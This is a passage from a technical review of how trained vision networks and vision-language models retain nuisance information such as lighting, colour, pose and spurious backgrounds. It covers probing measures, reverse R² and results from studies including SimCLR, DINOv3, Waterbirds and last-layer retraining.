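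x′ = Rx̄ + (x − x̄)

They chose R to align the direction in which the object averages differed most with the direction in which responses to a single object varied most, then the second direction of each kind, and so on. This preserves the variance between objects and within them, so invariance stays the same while factorization falls. In both areas, decoders became much worse at identifying the object.

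This edit can change what an unregularised probe can predict because it rotates the average responses but not the deviations from them. An invertible linear map of the whole response would leave the probe's predictions unchanged. Suppose two objects have average responses of (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and pose adds normally distributed variation with standard deviation 3 to the second number. A decoder can then always identify the object from the first number. If the edit moves the averages to (0, −1) and (0, 1), identity and pose both affect only the second number, and the best decoder is right 63% of the time.

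The layer (s + n, n) doesn't have this problem, because subtracting its second number from its first recovers s. A low factorization score can therefore mean either that the overlap has destroyed information or that a later step can undo the overlap.

### Separating a nuisance by changing the axes

To find out whether later steps could undo an overlap, an experimenter can search for axes that separate the variables. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this for the content of a picture and its artistic style, which is a nuisance when the task is to recognise objects. They combined 800 photographs with the styles of 800 paintings and learned a matrix Q that splits a layer h into three blocks:

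Qh = (content, style, residual)

Training made the content block similar for the same scene in different styles, and the style block similar for different scenes in the same style. The test of this split used 10,000 new pictures, each of which shared its style with 99 others and its content with another 99. The style ratio is the number of a picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block that share its style, divided by the same count for the content block. A ratio of 1 means that the two blocks group styles equally well. A corresponding ratio was calculated for content. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

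| Permitted change of axes | Ratio for style | Ratio for content |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Any well-behaved invertible matrix | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Sorting the neurons into groups separates content from style almost not at all, so most neurons must respond to both. Rotation helps, and stretching and shearing the axes help more. Since a rotation can't change the factorization score, the extra gain from stretching and shearing suggests that content and style overlap in Swin-Base in a way that a linear readout could partly undo. But some of that gain may come from scale, because nearest neighbours depend on it and an invertible matrix can enlarge whichever directions help with matching. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels before training, all the ratios stayed close to 1, so a flexible matrix doesn't produce the separation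 by itself. In ResNet-50, both ratios were only about 1.2 even with an invertible matrix.

The residual block holds what the other two leave over, but other nuisances can remain in all three. Saha and colleagues tested this in a vision experiment with a different split, trained on handwritten digits drawn in 100 styles. One block was for the exact content of the image and another for the digit's category, and style played no part in the training. The nearest neighbour of an image had the same style 19% of the time in the residual block, 14% in the content block and 15% in the category block. Style was therefore somewhat easier to recover from the residual block, but discarding that block would not have removed style from the other two.

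A second experiment shows that a residual can also contain information the task needs. Saha and colleagues trained ten small recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They then removed one block at a time while the networks ran.

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
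| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Removing either the motion block or the colour block reduced performance on one task almost to chance and barely affected the other. Removing the residual reduced performance on both tasks about equally, which suggests that it held information shared by both.

Some variation can't be attributed to a single variable. In the bump-and-dent example, the brightness of the top edge is the product of shape and light. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) handles such cases by dividing a representation into a lighting part, a content part and a joint part, and training the joint part on both objectives. Because the training imposes this division, the design doesn't show how an ordinary network stores lighting.

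### Predicting the activations from the nuisance

The invariance score requires images in which only the nuisance changes. Reverse predictivity requires only labelled images, so researchers can use it on ordinary photographs. The method, which Kutluozen and colleagues credit to Muzellec and Kar, turns the usual probe around and fits a linear regression from the nuisance to every activation:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting the activations) / (variance of the activations)

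Both quantities are sums over all the activations. If the nuisance is independent of everything else and its only effect on the layer is to add a multiple of a fixed vector, reverse R² equals 1 minus the invariance score. Reverse R² for illumination is 0.5 in (s, n), 0.67 in (s + n, n) and 0.0001 in (s, 0.01n).

The two measures differ when the effect of the nuisance depends on another variable. In the bump-and-dent layer (u, u·n), switching the light always flips the sign of the second number, so the invariance score is 0.5. But each number averages 0 under both lights, so reverse R² is 0.

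Reverse R² also has a ceiling. A regression on r variables can only predict movement within r dimensions, so it can't explain more variance than the r largest principal components hold:

reverse R² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

If the largest component of a layer holds 30% of the variance, a single nuisance can't have a reverse R² above 0.3, even if nothing else affects that component. Dividing reverse R² by this maximum gives the share of the attainable variance that the nuisance explains.

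Kutluozen and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv3, using the positions of the people and animals in their computer-drawn scenes. An ordinary linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, but reverse R² was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy reached 5%. A linear function of the positions therefore explains less than a fifth of the variance in DINOv3's activations. The remaining variance could reflect other properties of the scenes, such as skin colour and the direction each person faces, or a nonlinear encoding of position.

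A network can give better decoding of a nuisance even when the nuisance accounts for a smaller share of its representation. The largest of the three DINOv3 networks tested gave better position decoding than the smallest but had a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26).

Reverse R² also depends on how the network is trained. In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained networks to output two coordinates, with and without weight decay, which penalises large weights. Ordinary probes on the hidden layer had an R² of 1.000 in both cases, but reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. Their explanation is that reading a variable from a faint direction takes a large weight, so the penalty makes the variables needed for the output more prominent. It would not have this effect on a nuisance that the output doesn't depend on.

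### Less prominent but no less decodable

In some datasets, the nuisance takes up a smaller share of the trained network than of the untrained one. The table gives values for both networks on several image datasets. dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D contain rendered images of a single object against a plain background. CelebA contains face photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

| Images and network | Ordinary R², trained / untrained | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
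|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes, DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA, DINOv3 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites, DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the simplicity of the images. In 3D Shapes, a few factors such as colour and size account for 84% of the pixel variance, so an untrained network that merely stays close to its input gets a high reverse score.

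These rows show that a nuisance's share of the variance can fall sharply without the network discarding it. In CLIP, the factors of 3D Shapes account for 90% of the variance before training and 15% after it, but a linear probe recovers them almost equally well before and after training. Training made these factors less prominent relative to everything else but removed hardly anything that a linear probe could use.

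The ceiling is worth calculating because it can change which network scores higher. In the MPI3D row, the untrained network has a higher reverse R², but its variance is so concentrated that its ceiling is 0.96, compared with 0.35 for the trained network. The trained network's reverse R² is a larger share of its ceiling.

The result can also depend on how the experimenter codes the factors. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the untrained network leads by 0.56 when each circular factor is coded as a sine and a cosine, but the trained network leads by 0.08 when every factor is a single number. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six combinations of transformer and benchmark under three codings, and four combinations gave the same winner under all three. The dSprites and 3D Shapes results in the table are among those four, but the MPI3D result for DINOv3 held only for raw reverse R², and dividing by the ceiling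 changes the winner.

### Where in the spectrum the nuisance lies

Spectral concentration shows whether the nuisance dominates a few strong directions or is spread thinly over many. Reverse R² doesn't show this because it adds up the nuisance's effect over the whole layer. To compute spectral concentration, the experimenter keeps the first m principal components, where m is usually r, the number of independent variables. The experimenter then rescales each component to variance 1 and computes reverse R² for these alone. The result is the average fraction of a component's variance that a linear function of the chosen variables explains.

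The first twelve components of DINOv3 had a spectral concentration of 0.26 for the twelve positions in the drawn scenes, compared with 0.03 in the untrained copy. In one drawing style, 90% of the variance that the positions could predict was in the first 17 components of the trained network, while in the untrained copies it was in the first 55 to 59. Position therefore lies mostly among DINOv3's strongest directions, which also encode much other information.

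The score must fall as the number of components, m, grows well beyond r, because rescaling gives the weakest leftover component as much weight as the strongest. In DINOv3 it fell from 0.17 at 32 components to 0.01 at all 768. Kutluozen and colleagues note that the score would also fall for a layer holding three variables and a little noise, from above 0.95 at three components to below 0.30 at 64. Only the scores near m = r and the number of components needed to capture most of the predictable variance are informative.

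### Does the direction stay the same in another style?

A nuisance can have a fixed direction in the layer, or one that changes with the rest of the scene. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by training a probe under one condition and testing it under another. In the bump-and-dent layer, a probe trained to read the light only on bumps is right about every bump and wrong about every dent, because the sign of the second number reverses.

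Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same layouts in two styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle and the other with two horses. They trained a linear probe for position on one style and tested it on the other, after subtracting each style's average activations. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

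They regard this as their strongest evidence that training produces stable directions for position, but the transfer is only partial. Correlation ignores errors of scale, and the activations have different scales in the two styles. For DINOv3's summary vector of each image, R² was 0.16 when the probe was transferred one way between the styles and 0.31 the other way, even after they rescaled its output to suit the new style. The corresponding values for untrained copies of the network were about 0.01 and 0.02. Training did not help every network. CLIP's cross-style correlation was 0.34 with training and 0.31 without, while ResNet-50's was 0.27 with training and 0.46 without.

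### Small directions and curved codes

Variance measures how much a nuisance changes a layer's activations, which can be a poor guide to how much it changes the output. The layer (s, 0.01n), where s is reflectance and n is lighting, has an invariance score of 0.9999. But a linear readout with weights (1, 100) outputs s + n, so a change in lighting affects the output as much as an equal change in reflectance.

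The factorization score can also miss interference from a nuisance when the core feature is faint. Suppose the other variables cause a variance of 95 along one axis and 5 along a second, and the second axis identifies the object. The PCA version keeps only the first axis, because that axis alone holds more than 90% of the variance. A nuisance that moves the layer entirely along the second axis then gets a factorization score of 1, although it interferes directly with recognition. The covariance version gives 0.95, which also suggests little interference. An experimenter who cares about a particular core feature should measure the nuisance's overlap with that feature alone.

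Curved codes cause errors mainly in reverse predictivity and spectral concentration, because both use linear regression. If a layer stores a lamp's direction as (cos θ, sin θ), the lamp accounts for all of the layer's variance. Reverse R² is 1 if the experimenter codes the direction as a sine and a cosine, but only 0.30 if they code it as an angle in degrees. The invariance score avoids this error because it measures how far the activations move without predicting where they go. For the same reason, neither the invariance score nor factorization shows whether the code is straight or curved, or whether a linear reader could use it.

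These scores can also miss a nuisance stored in superposition, because a feature that is rarely active adds little to the average variance. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that such features would be better detected by transfer tests and by sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions, each active only occasionally. They also suggest using kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, to check for curved codes.

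## Do trained networks discard lighting, colour and pose?

Trained networks rarely seem to discard lighting, colour or pose completely. Probes usually recover these nuisances from hidden layers better than chance, sometimes even when the training rewarded invariance to them. Training does often make them harder to recover, and how much harder depends on the training objective, the layer and the nuisance. Experiments are most informative when they vary the nuisance independently of the answer and also compare the trained network with an untrained one, but few do both.

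### Suppressed or left alone?

By 2020, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had argued that networks compress irrelevant features away during training, but other researchers had decoded some, such as position, from networks trained on ordinary photographs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether training suppresses irrelevant features or leaves them as they were. Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks can distinguish these possibilities, because a probe should score lower after training if the feature is suppressed and about the same if it is left alone.

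The first dataset contained images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, in every combination. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained to classify these images by shape, texture or colour. Each network learned to distinguish seven values of its target feature, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. The second dataset contained images of large letters, each outlined with small copies of one letter. It used 23 letters, so chance accuracy was 4.3%. The features varied independently in the probes' data, so a probe could not decode one feature from its correlation with another.

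Linear probes already did well on the untrained networks. On AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random weights, they identified colour perfectly and got both the large and the small letters right more than 60% of the time. On an untrained ResNet-50, they got about 25% of the letters right. After training, probes for the target feature did better than the untrained baseline, unless the baseline was already perfect. Probes for the other features did worse than the baseline but better than chance, which suggests that training suppressed those features without discarding them.

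The above-chance probe scores are enough on their own to show that the networks hadn't discarded these features, because the features were independent. It is less certain that the networks suppressed them. A lower linear score could mean that a layer lost part of the feature, stored it in a nonlinear form or reduced its magnitude. Hermann and Lampinen fitted their probes by gradient descent, which is slow to find directions of small magnitude, so the reduced magnitude alone could have lowered the scores.

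The scores also fell from layer to layer through the last part of AlexNet, in both the trained and untrained networks. For the coloured shapes, Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the last two hidden layers to 29 units each, and linear readouts tend to be poor after random layers that narrow. The gap between the trained and untrained networks at the same layer is therefore better evidence about the effect of training than the decline with depth is.

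A probe can also score low on a feature that is relevant to the task. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour stayed almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape became less decodable than before training in two of the three layers tested. The networks favoured whichever feature was easier to decode from the untrained network.

A smaller experiment, without images, tested whether a nonlinear probe could find what a linear one missed. Each input consisted of 32 binary numbers. Half of them contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half a hard one, which depends on whether two of the numbers match. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it agreed only 80% of the time. As the easy feature became more reliable, the hard one became difficult to decode, and a probe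 with a hidden layer did little better than a linear probe. But probes could still read a single input number with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, even when the feature built from that half of the input was useless for the task. The network had kept much of the raw input but not the feature built from it, which it may never have computed.

### Lighting in a colour-constancy network

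Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, rewarded a network directly for invariance to lighting. They rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, each on a grey floor under eight spotlights. In every frame, each spotlight was off with probability one half and otherwise shone in one of seven colours at a random power. The network turned each frame into a vector z, and training minimised

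loss = −log [exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)]

Here zᵢ and zⱼ come from successive frames of the same cube, k runs over all the images in the batch except i, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is a constant, set to 1. The loss is low when successive frames have similar vectors and other frames have different ones. The lights changed at random between frames while the cube stayed the same, so a vector that depended on the lights would match the next frame's vector less closely.

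Ernst and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer. The probe for the cube's colour did poorly on the first two layers and much better on the fourth, whose 84 activations form the learned representation h. The probe for the lights did best on the early layers and got worse with depth. At h it was significantly less accurate than a probe on the raw pixels, but its accuracy never fell below 50% on any layer. They compare this with 12.5% for random guessing and conclude that the network retained some information about the lighting.

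The 12.5% baseline is too low to support that conclusion. It is the accuracy of guessing at random among a spotlight's eight possible states, but always predicting "off" would be right about half the time. If accuracy here means the share of spotlights classified correctly, as the 12.5% suggests, a score close to 50% is compatible with a layer that contains no information about the lights. The probe results show that lighting became harder to decode linearly with depth, but not that training caused this, because the comparison was with raw pixels rather than an untrained network. Each image has 3,072 pixel values and h has only 84 activations, so random layers of the same sizes might also have lost much of the lighting information.

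The network needs information about the lighting before h, whether or not any remains at h. The grey floor serves the same purpose as the white wall in the reflectance example. When Ernst and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the cubes from raw pixels, it gave strong weights to the edge where the cube meets the floor, with opposing colours such as red and green on either side. The classifier therefore compares the cube with the floor, much as a − b compares the surface with the wall.

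Another network trained on one white-lit picture of each cube, with software randomly shifting the picture's colours. Its accuracy in identifying the cubes was above the 2% expected by chance, but significantly below that of the network trained on changing lights. Shifting the colours of a whole picture seems a poor substitute for changing the light, which falls differently on each face of a cube.

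### What the projection head loses

SimCLR applies the same kind of loss to photographs. It makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. An encoder computes a representation h, and a small network called the projection head, g, turns h into z = g(h). The loss applies only to z. After training, users normally throw the head away and keep h.

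In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) found that a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising objects was more than 10 percentage points higher from h than from z. They suspected that the head removes information that other tasks need, such as an object's colour or orientation. To test this, they trained probes with a hidden layer to detect how an image had been altered from either h or g(h), each with 2,048 entries. For the last three rows of the table, they also added the alteration to SimCLR's training, so that the loss rewarded invariance to it.

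| What the probe predicts | Chance | From h | From g(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (0°, 90°, 180° or 270°) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The 80% in the first row is presumably the score for always answering "colour", the kind of baseline the spotlight experiment needed.

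Of the features tested in these experiments, rotation comes closest to being a discarded nuisance. A nonlinear probe predicted rotation well above chance from h, so the probe and the data were adequate, but it did almost no better than guessing from g(h). The two vectors have the same length, so a simple loss of dimensions can't explain the difference. A stronger probe might still have found a trace of rotation, and only comparing g(h) for the same picture at different rotations could show that it was gone. In the first row, training for invariance hardly worked. SimCLR's colour distortion includes turning pictures grey, yet the probe could still tell colour from greyscale 97.4% of the time from g(h).

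The position of the loss explains how h can retain so much. The loss depends on h only through g(h), so changes in h that leave g(h) the same don't affect it. If h = (s, n) and the head applies weights (1, 0), the nuisance n can stay in h without changing the loss. Without the head, the same loss would apply to h itself and penalise n directly. The loss doesn't reward keeping n either, so its position doesn't explain why h does keep it. One plausible reason is that an untrained network already contains the nuisance, as Hermann and Lampinen found for colour, and the loss creates little pressure to remove it before the head.

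*Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) contrasts this arrangement with an autoencoder, whose loss penalises any detail its decoder can't reconstruct. The literature review in *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024) describes most explanations of why projection heads help as theoretical. It concludes that heads improve the encoder's representation and that there is no compelling evidence that nonlinear heads are redundant.

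Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) later tested many more alterations in *Substance or Style*. They applied 30 to every image in ImageNet, including hue shifts, blur, noise and changes of artistic style. Their probes predicted which alteration, if any, an image had undergone. The 31 possible answers were equally common, so random guessing would be right about 3.2% of the time. The table gives the results for a SimCLR network whose head shortened the vector from 1,024 entries to 128.

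| Probe | Before the head | After the head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.2% | 72.2% | 16.1 points |
| One hidden layer, 128 units | 90.7% | 75.8% | 14.9 points |
| One hidden layer, about 16,000 units | 93.6% | 82.8% | 10.7 points |

The linear probe overstates how much information the head removes. About a third of the gap disappears with the widest probe, so the head kept some of the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some of the remaining gap may come from shortening the vector, which could lose information even without training. SimCLR wasn't trained with most of the 30 alterations, which probably helps explain why the scores after the head are much higher than those for rotation or noise in the earlier experiment.

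### Training objective and augmentation

Rashtchian and colleagues also compared six networks, using probes with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. The fairest comparison is between CAN, MAE and SimCLR, because all three had the same architecture and were trained on the same 300 million images.

| Network | Training objective | Accuracy on 31 alterations |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | fill in masked patches, match altered copies, predict noise | 98.3% |
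| MAE | fill in masked patches | 97.7% |
| ALIGN | match images with captions | 96.7% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 96.5% |
| Supervised | predict ImageNet labels | 94.1% |
| SimCLR | match altered copies | 93.1% |

All six networks retain much information about the alterations. The absolute scores are weak evidence about the effect of training, because a probe might also detect obvious alterations such as noise in an untrained network. The differences between CAN, MAE and SimCLR are better evidence that the training objective matters. SimCLR's extra errors were mostly on hue, brightness and saturation, which its colour distortion also changes. For example, its probe classified 45% of images with a certain hue shift as unaltered. Blur was also part of SimCLR's training, but the probe detected it about as well from SimCLR as from the other networks. Training with an alteration therefore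 doesn't guarantee that the encoder becomes less sensitive to it.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2023) changes the training objective to reduce feature suppression. It supplements the contrastive loss with tasks such as filling in missing regions or restoring colour, which a network can't do without retaining detail from the input. This fits the ranking in the table, where the two networks that filled in patches came first.

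Retaining information about the alterations didn't make objects harder to recognise. Rashtchian and colleagues trained one small network on CLIP's representation to predict both the object and the alteration. It identified 84.4% of objects in unaltered images, compared with 84.6% for a network trained on objects alone. Using the same hidden layer, it also identified the alterations with 95.5% accuracy. The researchers conclude that invariance doesn't explain why such representations are robust. The probe's accuracy on the alterations shows that the representation isn't invariant to them, but the evidence that it is robust comes from the object classifier.

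The evidence on augmentation strength (how heavily training images are randomly altered) is less direct. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the colour distortion and measured how well a linear classifier recognised objects from h.

| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

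Their explanation is that two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone without learning about objects. Stronger distortion makes this shortcut less useful. Supervised training doesn't involve matching crops, and stronger distortion slightly reduced its accuracy. These results show how useful h is for recognising objects, not how much colour it contains. To measure that, an experimenter would train encoders at several strengths and probe each one for hue, with an untrained encoder as the baseline.

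### Pose, position and single units

For pose and position, training often has the opposite effect from the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen saw. They cite a brain study by Hong and colleagues (2016), *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*. The ventral stream is the series of visual areas involved in recognising objects, and category-orthogonal properties are those, such as position, that don't determine an object's category. Information is explicit when a simple decoder can read it, so explicit information can increase in later areas without those areas gaining any information about the input.

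Artificial networks can show a similar pattern. Kutluozen and colleagues found that training made position easier to read from DINOv3, and training also made Lindsey and Issa's networks less invariant to pose. Training therefore does not always suppress nuisance features. Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks on a single narrow task, whereas DINOv3 learned without labels from varied images, in many of which position may have been useful.

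A network can retain information about a nuisance even when its individual units seem to lose it. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied an online game in which a player reports the direction of the central bird in a small flock. The nuisances are the direction of the surrounding birds, the layout of the flock and its position on the screen. The researchers fitted 75 seven-layer networks, each to one player's choices and response times.

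In these networks, linear decoders read the surrounding birds' direction with more than 90% accuracy at the third layer, where chance was 25%. Accuracy fell in later layers but stayed fairly high. Decoders for the flock's position kept improving until the second-to-last layer. The average information in a single unit about each nuisance also rose and then fell, but it fell much more steeply than decoding accuracy. A study of single units would therefore have exaggerated how much of this information the later layers had lost.

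This difference arises when many units each carry a little information about a nuisance. If switching the nuisance between two values shifts each unit by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise, the best guess of the nuisance's value from one unit is right 54% of the time. With 100 such units and independent noise, it is right 84% of the time.

Human players make more mistakes when the surrounding birds point the wrong way, so retaining that direction could help a network fitted to their choices. But Jaffe and colleagues also trained 75 networks to give the correct answer. The surrounding birds did not reduce these networks' accuracy, yet the birds' direction was about as decodable from the fifth and sixth layers as in the networks fitted to players. Among the fitted networks, decodability did not predict how many extra mistakes the surrounding birds caused. From the fourth layer on,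 the overlap between the activation directions used for the central bird and those used for the surrounding birds did predict it. Decoders can therefore show that the nuisance was present without showing how much it interfered.

### What survives to the output

Even the last step before the answer can retain nuisances. A language model ends by computing a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment it could produce next. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested three models that take both images and text, each with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They showed the models computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from the hidden layers and from the final logits. They kept all questions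 about the same image in the same part of the data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising images.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, using only questions whose correct answer was "yes". The first three rows show accuracy, averaged equally over the possible values. The last row shows the average error in the number of objects, so lower is better. The two largest sets contain 2 and 15 logits per layer, or roughly 70–80 and 500–600 in total.

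| Property | Baseline | Best hidden layer | Top 2 logits | All forms of "yes" and "no" (10–13) | 70–80 logits | 500–600 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object asked about | 12% | 85% | 14% | 36% | 85% | 85% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 89% | 56% | 65% | 81% | 87% |
| Its position in a 3 × 3 grid | 11% | 37% | 11% | 13% | 25% | 35% |
| Number of other objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

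The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contain little information about these properties. The larger sets of logits contain almost as much as the best hidden layer, although the extra logits belong to words the model was very unlikely to output. The best hidden layer was usually in the middle of the model, but the last layer did nearly as well.

Some rows are better evidence than others that a nuisance survived. The questions often mentioned colour, so the probe's accuracy may come partly from the question rather than the image. To check this, Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties that a question mentioned from those it didn't. The unmentioned ones were harder to predict, but probes still beat chance with the 10–13 forms of "yes" and "no". The length of the question also gives a clue to the number of objects, because each question used the shortest description that picked out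 a single object, and crowded scenes tend to need longer descriptions. Position gives the clearest evidence, because the questions never mentioned it.

Many commercial services reveal only the 20 highest logits for each answer, but outsiders can still recover some of this information from them. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave probes only these 20, the probes identified the colour 48% of the time and the size 67%, but the position only 16%. On two of the tasks, probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 questions.

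The full set of logits can be expected to retain so much, because the logits are weighted sums of the last layer's rescaled activations and normally far outnumber them. Unless the weights are unusually redundant, the logits determine the rescaled activations, so a linear probe can read from the logits anything it could read from those activations. It is surprising, though, how few logits are enough.

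These models can therefore give the same one-word answer wherever the object is, while the scores that determine that answer depend on its position. The probe for position fell to chance only when it used just the top two logits. Even then, position could affect how often the model is right, as direct sun did in the cup example.

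## Are spurious cues removed from the representation or only from the decision?

When a network stops relying on a spurious cue, often only its decision has changed, not its representation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took image classifiers that relied heavily on the background and removed most of the errors by retraining only the last layer. The earlier layers did not change, so they kept whatever information they had about the background. It is less clear whether training the whole network to resist the cue removes it from the representation, because researchers usually measure how well such networks recognise the object and seldom probe them for the background.

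### Water birds and land birds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by combining photographs of birds with photographs of land or water. The task is to say whether the bird is a water bird or a land bird. Kirichenko and colleagues give the number of training images in each group:

| | On land | On water |
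|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Average accuracy hides this failure, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. For the background-only classifier, it is 0%. A ResNet-50 they trained in the ordinary way had 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

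Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the network's weights: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Training requires a group label for each image, but the finished network takes only the image as input. The new objective can achieve very little on its own, because a large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is close to zero in all the groups, the two objectives have the same solution. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked well only if they also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair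 and the spurious cue is gender.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that can't fit all its training examples has to make some mistakes. Ordinary training concentrates them in the small groups, where they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO avoids this by minimizing the loss on the worst group.

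These figures describe only the network's answers, so they can't show whether group DRO made the network discard the background or just give it little weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the biased images in the ordinary way, without using group labels.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest. In a ResNet-50, the frozen part turns each image into a vector of 2,048 activations.
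3. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. The validation set of Waterbirds has 133 images in each of its smallest groups, so a balanced set contains 532.
4. Rescale each activation to mean 0 and variance 1, and train a new last layer on the balanced set by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

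The final layer is a linear probe for the type of bird, trained on balanced data and then used as the classifier. In the table, "no minority groups" means that training included no images of water birds on land, land birds on water or blond men until the last step.

| Images used to train the network | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all groups | 74.9% | 92.9% |
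| Waterbirds, no minority groups | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA, all groups | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, no minority groups | 21.7% | 89.0% |

A linear layer can only weight the activations it receives, so bird type must have been linearly decodable from them before retraining. The main problem was therefore that the old weights gave the background too much influence. Retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2% when groups were weighted as in the training set, because the background is a useful clue in that mix.

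Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual biased images reached 73.8% accuracy in its worst group on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced images. The network's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

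That additivity explains the pattern. Suppose the network predicts "water bird" when the total is positive, the bird contributes 2 or −2, and the background contributes 3 or −3. A water bird on land then scores 2 − 3 = −1 and is misclassified, but on a grey background, which contributes 0, it scores 2 and is classified correctly. If retraining shrinks the background's contribution to 0.5 or −0.5 and leaves the bird's unchanged, the water bird on land scores 1.5 and is also classified correctly.

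### Where the core feature came from

In the Waterbirds experiments, most of the networks' information about birds came from pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, rather than from the biased images. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only the last layer on balanced data, and reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group. When they started from random weights instead, deep feature reweighting reached only 53.9%.

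CelebA is better evidence that networks learn the core feature despite a spurious cue. Retraining the last layer of a network trained from random weights on the biased faces gave 85.0%, compared with 73.1% from ImageNet features alone.

Another experiment trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the object that defined the label, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied entirely on that easy digit and had 0% worst-group accuracy. But a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer with balanced data could still tell 7 from 9 with 99% worst-group accuracy.

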